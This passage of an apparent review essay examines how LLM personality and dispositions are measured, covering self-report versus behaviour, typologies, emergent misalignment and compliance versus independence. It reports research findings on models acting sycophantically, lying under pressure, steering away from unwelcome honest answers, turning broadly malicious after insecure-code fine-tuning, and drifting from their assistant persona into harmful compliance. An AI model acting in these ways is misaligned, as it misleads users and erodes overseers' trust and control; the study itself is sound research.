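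Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They rewrote questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, then turned each statement into situations where a user must choose between two actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each situation fitted its statement, and the models answered in their own words.

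All 25 models in the study rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This comparison is a little unfair, because the midpoint of the scale needn't correspond to giving impulsive advice in half of these particular dilemmas. It's more worrying that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice. The researchers used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so the models weren't just following an obvious social norm.

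### Does a model know when it will give way?

A model might predict poorly how it compares with other models but still predict accurately which situations make it behave badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine sets of tasks covering behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules. In the sycophancy tasks, they measured for each exam subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

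When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were about as accurate, with a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

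So the models' answers seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave, but hardly any about how each model differs from other assistants. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models estimated a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A developer who can't test a behaviour directly might get a less flattering estimate by asking about other AI systems.

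Larger and more recent models were not clearly better at predicting themselves, although the study couldn't rule out a small improvement. Training a model on records of its own behaviour made it better at the kind of prediction it had practised. But the training also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing an earlier version of itself.

### When do self-reports work?

The best evidence for self-report comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*. The researchers repeated the earlier paper's tasks with 11 models but asked about the specific behaviour in each task. For example, they asked whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, far more strongly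 than broad traits do.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behavior averaged 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, close to the human figure. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. Much of the earlier failure may therefore come from asking about traits that were too broad.

But a model that can see its earlier answers may simply act consistently with them. The researchers checked for this by putting the questions and the task in separate conversations.

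| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The correlation for honesty mostly held across separate conversations, but the one for sycophancy disappeared. Some self-reports are therefore informative about behaviour in other conversations. For sycophancy, however, a model's behaviour after the questionnaire was unrelated to its behaviour without it, which suggests that the questions had changed the behaviour they were meant to predict.

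The stereotype task also has a strong and stable correlation, but in the wrong direction. Models gave more stereotyped answers in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The self-reports could therefore help predict behaviour if the reader knew about this reversal, but would be misleading if taken at face value.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. All these correlations compare different settings of the same model, so they don't show that a model that describes itself as more honest than its competitors is more honest. A published profile would need to show that.

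The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one option in both parts, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" in the paired comparisons, because the researchers then left out the pairs on which it had no clear preference.

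This suggests that forced choices can hide a real connection between what models say they value and what they choose. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. Some gave so few definite answers that hardly any choices were left to rank. The correlation of 0.7 therefore applies when a model has to choose, and models often don't choose when they are free not to.

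### What does a sound behavioural measure need?

Observing what a model does avoids relying on its description of itself, but it doesn't remove response bias. Suppose a model has to choose between two gambles labelled A and B, and picks B 80% of the time regardless of what the gambles are. The model will seem to take risks 80% of the time if B is always the riskier gamble, but only 20% of the time if A is. If each label is the riskier one in half of the problems, the overall figure will be 50%, and comparing the two halves will reveal the bias.

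Meyer and colleagues found that choices between gambles had the same problem as questionnaires: models looked consistent mainly when the test was unbalanced. This part of their evidence is weaker because their main analysis included only a few such tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that takes more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, as people often do, could look biased toward one position even if it wasn't. The tasks were also multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to longer conversations.

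Free-form replies avoid the labels but still need scoring. The AI judges in Contreras's study relied heavily on length when they rated verbosity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Automatic counts can be worse. Contreras counted phrases associated with refusals, and people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded. The MTI's word-counting scripts could fail in the same way.

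Choices are also better evidence when they have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A test that only scored their answers could miss the second tendency, because a model can't give a sycophantic answer to a question it has avoided.

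The test also needs enough repetitions to show how much of a result is noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect prediction could reach given the noise in each measurement. They dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or hardly varied. They also chose their methods on one set of situations and evaluated them once on another, which reduces the risk of finding a chance pattern by trying many analyses.

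Even a careful behavioural test may not tell us much about other situations. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI model write new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones, and measured how the models behaved in them. This was their most expensive method, yet its average correlation with behaviour in the original tasks was only 0.14. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, for one set of tasks about harmful actions by AI agents. Some of the new scenarios may have been poor imitations, but a score from one set of prompts still needs testing on another before it is treated as evidence of a general disposition.

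## Do AI models fall into distinct kinds?

AI models could fall into distinct types even though taxometric tests have found almost none in human personality. Most human traits depend on many small genetic and environmental influences, which tend to add up to a continuum. Companies, however, build models in separate lines, and a single decision, such as whether to reward a model for agreeing with users, can affect every model a company sells. This could create gaps between groups of models.

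Such a gap might only reflect what companies have chosen to sell. Shops can stock only 40-watt and 60-watt light bulbs, but wattage is still a continuum. *Fusian* (2026), a method for giving a model MBTI traits, shows that developers can make the versions in between. It tests a model after every training step and keeps versions at evenly spaced strengths of the trait. A type label might suit the models now on sale but stop working when someone releases one that falls in the gap.

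### What would count as evidence?

The simplest evidence for distinct kinds would be a gap in the scores, with many firm models, many yielding ones and few in between. As with the MBTI, a single peak in the scores wouldn't rule out types. A gap among ten models could also easily arise by chance.

A more formal method is latent profile analysis, which treats the scores as a mixture of bell curves, one for each group. Adding curves always lets the mixture fit the data at least as well, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

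BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of models).

The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the mixture. Suppose we have firmness scores for 100 models. One bell curve has two parameters, an average and a width. Two curves have five, an average and a width for each plus the share of models in the first group. The penalty for the three extra parameters is 3 × ln(100), or about 13.8, so two groups get a better BIC only if the data are at least 1,000 times more probable with two curves than with one. Even then, there may not be two kinds of model, because two bell curves also fit a lopsided continuum better than one does.

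The most useful evidence for distinct kinds would be a group label that predicts behaviour better than the scores used to assign it. Suppose that all yielding models drop correct warnings about 60% of the time and all firm ones about 10%, regardless of their scores within each group. A hospital could then predict a model's behaviour better from its label than from its exact score. If the rate instead rises steadily with the score, replacing the score with a label only loses information. Researchers should check this on models they didn't use to find the groups.

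### Nine models in six groups

In *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) used latent profile analysis to group language models. GPT-4o generated 640 statements about society, and experts checked them. The statements covered four worldviews: hierarchy (respect for authority and order), egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. The researchers asked 28 models to rate their agreement with the statements from 1 to 5, but grouped only nine of the models. They reduced each model's answers to four scores, fitted mixtures of bell curves to the scores, and chose the number of groups with the lowest BIC.

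They found six groups, three with two models each and three with one, and gave them names such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Detached Analyst". They concluded that models have coherent worldviews instead of simply lying at different points on ideological spectrums.

Li and colleagues compared only mixtures of two to six groups, so their analysis couldn't have found just one group. It also couldn't show whether seven or more would have had a better BIC than six.

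Nine models are far too few for this method. If each group has its own averages, widths and correlations, as the paper's formula allows, six groups need 89 parameters, but the data consist of only 36 scores. If a group has only one member, its bell curve can also keep narrowing around that model, which raises the likelihood without limit unless the software sets a minimum width. BIC's penalty doesn't reliably prevent this.

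The published scores look much more like a continuum. All four are strongly correlated (absolute correlations range from 0.71 to 0.92), and a single dimension accounts for about 88% of their variance. We can place each model on that dimension by adding its scores for hierarchy and individualism and subtracting the other two.

| Model | Position | Group |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5 20B | −0.88 | Disillusioned Egalitarian |
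| GLM-4 9B | −0.48 | Co-operative Optimist |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.45 | Co-operative Optimist |
| Phi-4 | −0.11 | Detached Analyst |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.21 | Calibrated Generalist |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.37 | Competitive Centrist |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | Competitive Centrist |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | Structured Institutionalist |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | Structured Institutionalist |

Each group is a range on the same scale. Llama and GPT-4o are in different groups although they are only 0.07 apart, hardly more than the 0.05 between GPT-4o and Gemini, which are in the same group.

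The names are also doubtful. Of the nine models, InternLM, the "Disillusioned Egalitarian", agreed least with the egalitarian statements. The models' egalitarianism scores correlate at about −0.92 with their average agreement with those statements, so the score is probably reversed. A factor's direction is arbitrary unless the researcher fixes it. The line itself may partly reflect response style, since InternLM mostly answered near the middle of the response scale, while Gemini gave stronger answers.

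The groups don't always predict how a model will react. In another part of the study, the researchers told models that none of five peers agreed with their answers. GLM and Qwen are both Co-operative Optimists, but GLM's average fatalism score rose from 3.00 to 3.71, while Qwen's rose only from 2.81 to 2.92. This is only one pair of models and one reaction, and their positions on the line don't predict the difference either.

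### Why more models may not be enough

Taxometric tests usually need hundreds of cases. There are thousands of language models online, but most are modified copies of a few originals. Of the 28 models that Li and colleagues tested, 19 came from Alibaba, Meta or Google, and seven were different sizes of Qwen2.5.

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent cases. When we estimate an average from groups of equal size, the effective number of cases is

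number of models ÷ (1 + (models per developer − 1) × correlation within a developer).

Li and colleagues' 28 models came from eight developers, an average of 3.5 each. If the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.5, the 28 models provide about as much information as 28/(1 + 2.5 × 0.5), or 12, independent models. The true figure would be lower because the number of models per developer is so uneven.

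Groups of related models can also be mistaken for types. If a sample contains seven versions of Qwen and six of Llama, a clustering algorithm may find a Qwen group and a Llama group. These groups are real, but they only reproduce model families we already knew about. A more interesting type would include models from several developers and predict something about a new developer's model. This is harder to test because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

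### Are base models a separate kind?

The most plausible boundary is between base models and post-trained models. Jeong calls the one base model in the MTI study a systematic outlier, but only one of the other nine models came from the same base. All six base models in Serapio-García and colleagues' study failed checks that the better post-trained models passed, but this may only mean that base models are bad at answering questionnaires.

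Other results suggest that post-training moves a model within a range of characters that already exists. *The Assistant Axis* had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and looked for the main dimensions along which their activations differed. These were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because the researchers gave the base version text that the post-trained one had written. But base models also described themselves more often in supportive, professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, when the researchers pushed their activations towards the Assistant.

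The same weights can also behave in both ways. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might. Post-training still has some effect outside the chat format. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

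Researchers could look for a boundary by saving several versions of a model during post-training and checking whether its scores jump or change steadily. They would need to do this for several families of models.

### Emergent misalignment

A single model could also have distinct states. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humanity. This effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

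*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the control experiment, which used the same kind of code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the general misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. What the code implied about its author seems to matter.

This makes sense if the model has learned to portray whole characters. On the account that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, pre-training gives a language model a probability distribution over characters the Assistant might be. Each training example then raises the probability of characters who would respond that way and lowers the probability of the others. For example, suppose that a model gives a 99% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious one writes insecure code half of the time, and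 the conscientious one 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

After two examples it is 0.96. Real training takes many more steps, but this simple case shows how a lesson about code could affect answers on every subject.

Some related results look even more like a change of character. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another learned to talk like the good Terminator from the second film, but behaved like the evil one when told that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set.

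An online commenter on the article by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory explains such results only after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Someone replied that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, which would be odd for a careless programmer. The commenter disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters published predictions before running new experiments.

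### Is misalignment a matter of degree?

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and varied the amount and kind of training. They measured how often the models gave such answers on that subject and on others, and found a smooth relationship between the two rates. If fine-tuning replaced one character with another, we might expect bad behaviour to appear suddenly.

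To compare the rates, they converted each one to a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the results were close to a straight line:

position on the new subject = intercept + slope × position on the trained subject.

If the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.8, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe DIY advice about 31% of the time. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time will give unsafe DIY advice about 62% of the time. For most pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation explained a median of 94% of the variance in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice.

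A model's average behavior can change smoothly during training even if the model switches between distinct characters. For example, it could play a reckless character in 30% of conversations and a careful one in the rest, and training could gradually raise the reckless share. To detect this, researchers would need to check whether individual conversations fall into two groups.

The slopes are more informative. If training only changed how often one thoroughly reckless character appeared, unsafe advice should be about equally common on every subject. Sycophancy was roughly as common on every subject, but unsafe advice wasn't, and how far it spread depended on which of the model's layers the researchers trained. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A model could learn to give bad medical advice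 with little effect on its DIY advice, which a single all-or-nothing character can't explain.

"Misaligned" doesn't seem to be one type either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be chance. But earlier work they cite found a similar pattern, in which training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

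The persona selection model can accommodate this if there are several bad characters, since an author of insecure code might be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic. But if researchers can add a character for every new profile, the theory becomes very hard to distinguish from one with several continuous traits.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests a different kind of boundary, a minimum model size for emergent misalignment. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But unsafe behaviour also spread in Mukherjee and colleagues' models, which had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The two studies used different training data, so any size threshold probably depends on the data.

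### Characters and directions inside the model

Nadaf looked for the source of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B before the model had any harmful training. The model read the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf added these directions to the original model's activations, it began to give misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, reaching as much as 45.4%.

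This result fits both views. The model already had something like a reckless character, as the persona selection model predicts, but the effect came in degrees. Removing the same directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which weakens the evidence. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference in answers between models trained on insecure code and those trained on educational code. The models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

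If misalignment were a distinct state, we might also expect it to work the same way in different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately trained models have similar directions for misalignment, but that it is unclear whether the models use the same internal components.

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model is from its usual Assistant character. In long conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, models gradually moved away from the Assistant, and those further away were more likely to answer a harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. These changes look continuous, but some answers changed in kind when the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant. Qwen 3 32B, playing a software debugger, stopped calling itself Qwen and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade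 of experience, with no obvious halfway point between the two names.

A separate state should also be hard to leave. In one conversation, a prompt had Qwen play a criminal information broker, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor", which suggests a state the model tends to return to. But they also found that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on its previous position, which is more like a continuous scale that each message resets than a separate state.

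The methods behind the Assistant Axis favour a continuum. Principal component analysis always finds dimensions, even in data from separate groups, just as clustering always finds groups. The analysis also averaged many replies for each role, which would hide any switching between characters. The researchers think the Assistant probably doesn't correspond exactly to a single direction.

Even if characters fall into distinct kinds, the models that play them may not. Gemma2 and Qwen3 might both be able to play a firm adviser and an eager-to-please one, and differ only in how often they play each. The characters would then be types, but the difference between the models would be a matter of degree.

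## Can a profile be neutral about compliance and independence?

Jeong thinks neither end of the scale from firm to yielding is better. Under its rule of neutral polarity, the MTI treats both ends of every axis as legitimate dispositions whose advantages and drawbacks depend on the situation. For example, a Guided model follows instructions faithfully but may be easy to manipulate, and a Fluid model adapts readily but may be inconsistent.

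It is harder to be neutral about compliance and independence in AI models than in people at a career workshop. A model that obeys everyone will help criminals, and people can't correct a model's mistakes if it obeys nobody.

### Where neutral polarity comes from

The MBTI, which describes people, is also presented as neutral. Isabel Myers called her book about the types *Gifts Differing* (1980), and people who give the test usually tell clients that no type is better than another.

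In 1937 Gordon Allport, a founder of trait psychology, argued that psychologists should describe people without judging them. He separated personality from character, which he defined as "personality evaluated". Two employers might agree that a woman rarely changes her mind but disagree about whether this makes her principled or stubborn. Allport thought psychologists should study how often she changes her mind and leave that judgment to ethics.

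Allport also put this into practice in 1936, when he and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English words that describe people and put those that mainly express approval or disapproval, such as "worthy", in a separate list. Much of the later research that led to the Big Five started from their list of more neutral words.

### The case for measuring first

The best argument for neutrality is that different jobs need different models. A novelist's assistant should drop its idea for the ending if the novelist dislikes it, but a pharmacist's assistant shouldn't drop a correct warning about a dose because a customer is annoyed. If a test counts giving way as a fault, the novelist has to correct for that judgement when using the score.

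Neutral scores also separate disagreements about how often a model gives way from disagreements about how often it should. More testing can settle only the first kind. ImpactBench's scores mix the two.

Another reason for the MTI to be neutral is that Jeong wanted to know the normal range of behaviour before calling any of it a disorder. We still know very little about that range for AI models.

These are good reasons to publish a plain score, but they don't show that every trait has two acceptable ends or that giving each end a friendly name is harmless.

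### Can the names be neutral?

The MTI's names for the two ends of Resilience are "Tough" and "Brittle", and "Tough" clearly sounds better. Philosophers call words like these thick concepts, because they describe and evaluate at the same time. Bernard Williams, who made the term well known in 1985, gave examples such as "courage" and "brutality". A thin concept, such as "good" or "wrong", evaluates something without describing it in much detail.

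Philosophers disagree about whether one can split a thick concept into a description and an evaluation. R. M. Hare thought so, and on his view "courageous" means something like "willing to face danger for a goal", plus approval. Williams and John McDowell doubted it, because someone who didn't see the point of praising courage might not be able to tell which new actions other people would call courageous.

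If Hare is right, we could fix the MTI by renaming its axes. That would work for Reactivity, where the published score is just a difference in length and nothing in the calculation implies that a difference is bad. It wouldn't work for Resilience, because that score depends on the quality of a model's answers, which Jeong judges by whether they are complete, give reasons and (when the prompt contains a false premise) get the facts right. A low score means that the answers got worse under stress, so people would still prefer a high-scoring model whatever we called the two ends.

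Compliance is in between, because we can count how often a model changes its opinion without approving or disapproving, but the word "Guided" suggests that someone sensible is doing the guiding. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jeong writes that Gemma2 "capitulates" to every challenge. Both words describe the same ten or so conversations, but they would probably lead a buyer to different conclusions.

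In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova discusses a similar problem in research on happiness. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it is about something we can't define without a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because scientists have to decide what counts as living well before they can test it. "Post-training makes models more resilient" is another, if resilience means continuing to give good answers.

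Alexandrova would let scientists keep making mixed claims, but she asks them to state the value judgement openly, check whether people disagree about it, and consult those it affects. This seems like a better rule for the MTI than neutrality on every axis. Hardly anyone will object if a test counts accurate answers as better than inaccurate ones, so the MTI's description of Resilience could include that judgement. People do disagree about how readily a model should give way, so for Compliance it makes sense to publish the rate and let users decide.

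### Are both ends always acceptable?

Suppose someone adds a fifth axis to the MTI for how often a model makes up sources when a user asks for references. We could name its ends Grounded and Inventive, and both would sound fine even though people who ask for references want real ones. It's very hard to think of a job for which a model should secretly invent them.

A defender of neutral polarity could reply that the rule applies only to traits that are useful at both ends. This is reasonable, but deciding which traits qualify is a value judgement. A profile without axes for lying or cheating looks more neutral than one that has them, even though leaving them out was also a choice.

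In research on people, leaving evaluative words out of the list of adjectives similarly affected which factors researchers found. When Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller put those words back, they found seven factors instead of five. The two new ones were about how good or bad people think they are.

A trait can also be bad at both ends. A model that gives up every opinion is not much use as an adviser, and neither is one that keeps its opinion whatever it is told. The MTI's pushback test makes it hard to distinguish firmness from closed-mindedness, because it mixes pressure with claims of evidence. In Jeong's example about remote work, the first challenge is polite but says that most studies show the opposite. The third cites *Harvard Business Review* and the consultancy McKinsey, and the fifth suggests that the model doesn't understand the topic well enough to have an opinion. If most studies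 really did show the opposite, a sensible person would change their mind at the first challenge and ignore the fifth.

The models differ in how often and how soon they change their opinions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its opinion in only 30% of the conversations, but always at the first challenge. Llama 3.1 changed its opinion in 50%, and held out until the fourth challenge on average. Llama has the higher Compliance score, even though it held out much longer. We can't tell from the scores whether DeepSeek gave way so quickly out of respect for evidence or eagerness to please.

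### Different kinds of compliance

Jeong's data give no reason to think that a Guided model follows instructions well, though readers might expect that from the label. The table shows how five of the ten models did on the formatting rules (such as writing exactly three sentences or using no adjectives), the pushback test and the false premises.

| Model | Rules followed | Opinions changed | Quality kept under false premises |
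|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 0.901 | 1.00 | 0.933 |
| Qwen3 | 0.947 | 0.00 | 0.806 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.681 | 0.70 | 0.827 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.738 | 0.00 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.500 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Qwen3 followed formatting rules better than the other nine models but never changed its opinion. Across the nine post-trained models, the correlation between these two kinds of compliance was 0.002, and Jeong concludes that they are fully independent.

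The conclusion may be right, but a figure so close to zero looks more precise than it is. The correlation rises to about 0.32 if we leave out SmolLM2 and falls to about −0.25 if we leave out Phi-4-mini instead.

Jeong also mentions another possible explanation. Most models followed the formatting rules well, with scores between 0.681 and 0.947, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. The standard formula, for a straight-line relationship, is

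correlation in the narrow range = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where *r* is the correlation in the full range and *u* is the narrow spread divided by the full spread. If the true correlation were 0.50 and these nine models had only half the usual spread, we should expect a correlation of about 0.28. So a narrow range could hide part of a relationship, but it wouldn't reduce a correlation of 0.50 to zero without some help from chance.

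Gemma2, which gave up every opinion, kept 93% of its normal quality when a question contained a false premise, while Qwen3, which gave up none, kept 81%, the lowest of the ten models. Jeong calls this a paradox and suggests that social pressure and false information affect models through separate channels. The correlation between changing opinions and resisting false premises, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.07 in the nine post-trained models. This is compatible with separate channels, though the sample is just as small. The score also includes how complete and well argued the answers were, so 81% doesn't mean that Qwen3 believed 19% of the false claims.

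Jeong suggests that a company buying a model should test both whether it resists disagreement and whether it accepts false information in a question, because a model that does the first could also do the second. This advice holds even if the exact correlations don't.

A model can be labelled I (Independent) and still be of no use to a hospital that needs it to stand by its warnings. The base version of Llama 3.1 gets the label, like Qwen3, because it never changed its opinion. But it followed only half of the formatting rules, and it resisted false premises largely because it didn't engage with the questions.

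Researchers who study sycophancy have been splitting it up too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which Jeong cites as an influence on the MTI, distinguishes agreeing with a user's mistake from praising the user excessively. It reports that the two have separate directions inside models, and that either can be strengthened or weakened with little effect on the other. ELEPHANT, a test presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, measures "social sycophancy", which means protecting the user's self-image. A model may do this without stating anything false, for example by telling someone they were right to ignore a friend's wedding.

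### Who is obeyed, and about what?

Much of the apparent conflict between compliance and independence disappears once we say who wants the model to do what. Most people would probably agree about the cases below.

| Who is asking | What they want | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| A user | A different tone in their own wedding speech | Give way |
| A user | Agreement that a wrong dose is safe | Hold its position |
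| The company running a ticket service | Answers about trains only | Give way |
| A web page that the model is reading | The user's password | Ignore it |
| The people responsible for the model | A halt to a task so that they can correct it | Give way |
| Anyone | Help with making a chemical weapon | Refuse |

A model that did all of this would comply in three of the six cases and act independently in the other three. A model that got every case wrong would too, so an average over the six cases can't distinguish them.

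Independence from a flattering or insistent user therefore differs from independence from legitimate correction, and a developer could easily want a lot of the first and none of the second. Even so, training a model to resist users might also make it resist its developers, for example if it learns to trust its own judgement over everyone else's. The MTI can't show whether this happens, because the only pushback in its test comes from an ordinary user with an opinion.

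### What do developers ask for?

AI companies have to take a position on how compliant or independent their models should be, and two of them publish it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. A model should obey developers and users except in specific categories of request, where it should refuse or give only safe help. The Model Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI issued a newer version in August 2026.

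OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants models to follow this ranking instead of working out for themselves what would be best. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

Anthropic relies more on the model's own values. The January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should be like a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job. It attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, so it aims to give Claude better values, knowledge and wisdom. But it also limits Claude's independence. Claude may argue with Anthropic and may refuse to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It shouldn't lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, or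 resist being corrected or shut down.

Both companies want a model to resist a user who asks for something dangerous and to accept correction, so neither wants one that is simply Guided or simply Independent. They differ mainly on what a model should rely on when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's approach makes a model easier to predict, as long as the rules cover the situation. Anthropic's may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but it depends heavily on whether training produces the values in the document.

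Neither ranking is neutral about whose interests count. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany praises Anthropic's openness and points out that the constitution generally puts the company's interests ahead of those of users and the businesses that deploy Claude. A bank choosing a model might reasonably want to know this, and a score for compliance with users wouldn't reveal it.

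These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. On its website, Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that the document doesn't fully fit some specialised models. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec. The tests cover only text conversations, and OpenAI says they use few prompts for such a broad document. When a user asks for something the Model Spec forbids, the model complies with the Spec by refusing the user, so in that case "compliance" means almost the opposite of what it means in the MTI.

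### Do personality letters predict safety?

*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried to find out which of the MBTI's supposedly neutral letters are safer, using models that are now old. The researchers gave 11 models a Chinese or English version of the test and shuffled the answer options each time. They measured agreement between tests with a coefficient called kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With numbered options, kappa ranged from −0.04 to 0.46, so they averaged 30 tests for each model to get a stable result.

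They then took the 16 Chinese and 16 English models from *Machine Mindset*, each trained to have one of the MBTI types, and tested them on privacy, fairness and toxic language. The models had similar general ability, but their safety results differed:

- More introverted models did better on privacy and worse on fairness and toxicity.
- More sensing models did better on privacy and fairness and worse on toxicity.
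- More feeling models did better on toxicity. On privacy and fairness, they did worse in Chinese and better in English.
- More perceiving models did better on fairness. On privacy, they did better in Chinese and worse in English.

No letter was safer in every way, which fits the idea that each has advantages and drawbacks. But the results may have little to do with personality. *Machine Mindset* trained each model on different text, which could have directly changed its behaviour on privacy questions. That could also explain why some results reversed between the two languages.

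Zhang and colleagues also changed a model's personality by altering its activations. Moving it from ISTJ to ISTP improved its privacy result by about 43% and its fairness result by about 10%, in relative terms. This is better evidence because the researchers changed the model themselves, but the direction they added to the activations may have affected more than the model's preference for keeping options open.

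The paper also compares 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Extraversion rose in eight pairs, sensing in nine and judging in eight. Leaving out pairs that didn't change, if each change were a coin toss, splits at least this uneven would happen about 7% to 11% of the time for each trait, so this is weak evidence at most. More extraverted models were also easier to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. If extraversion itself made models less safe, it would be odd for safety training to increase it.

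The researchers don't claim that the right personality can make a model safe. Someone who wants to know whether a model protects private information should test that instead of inferring it from a letter in its personality type.

### A score that takes sides

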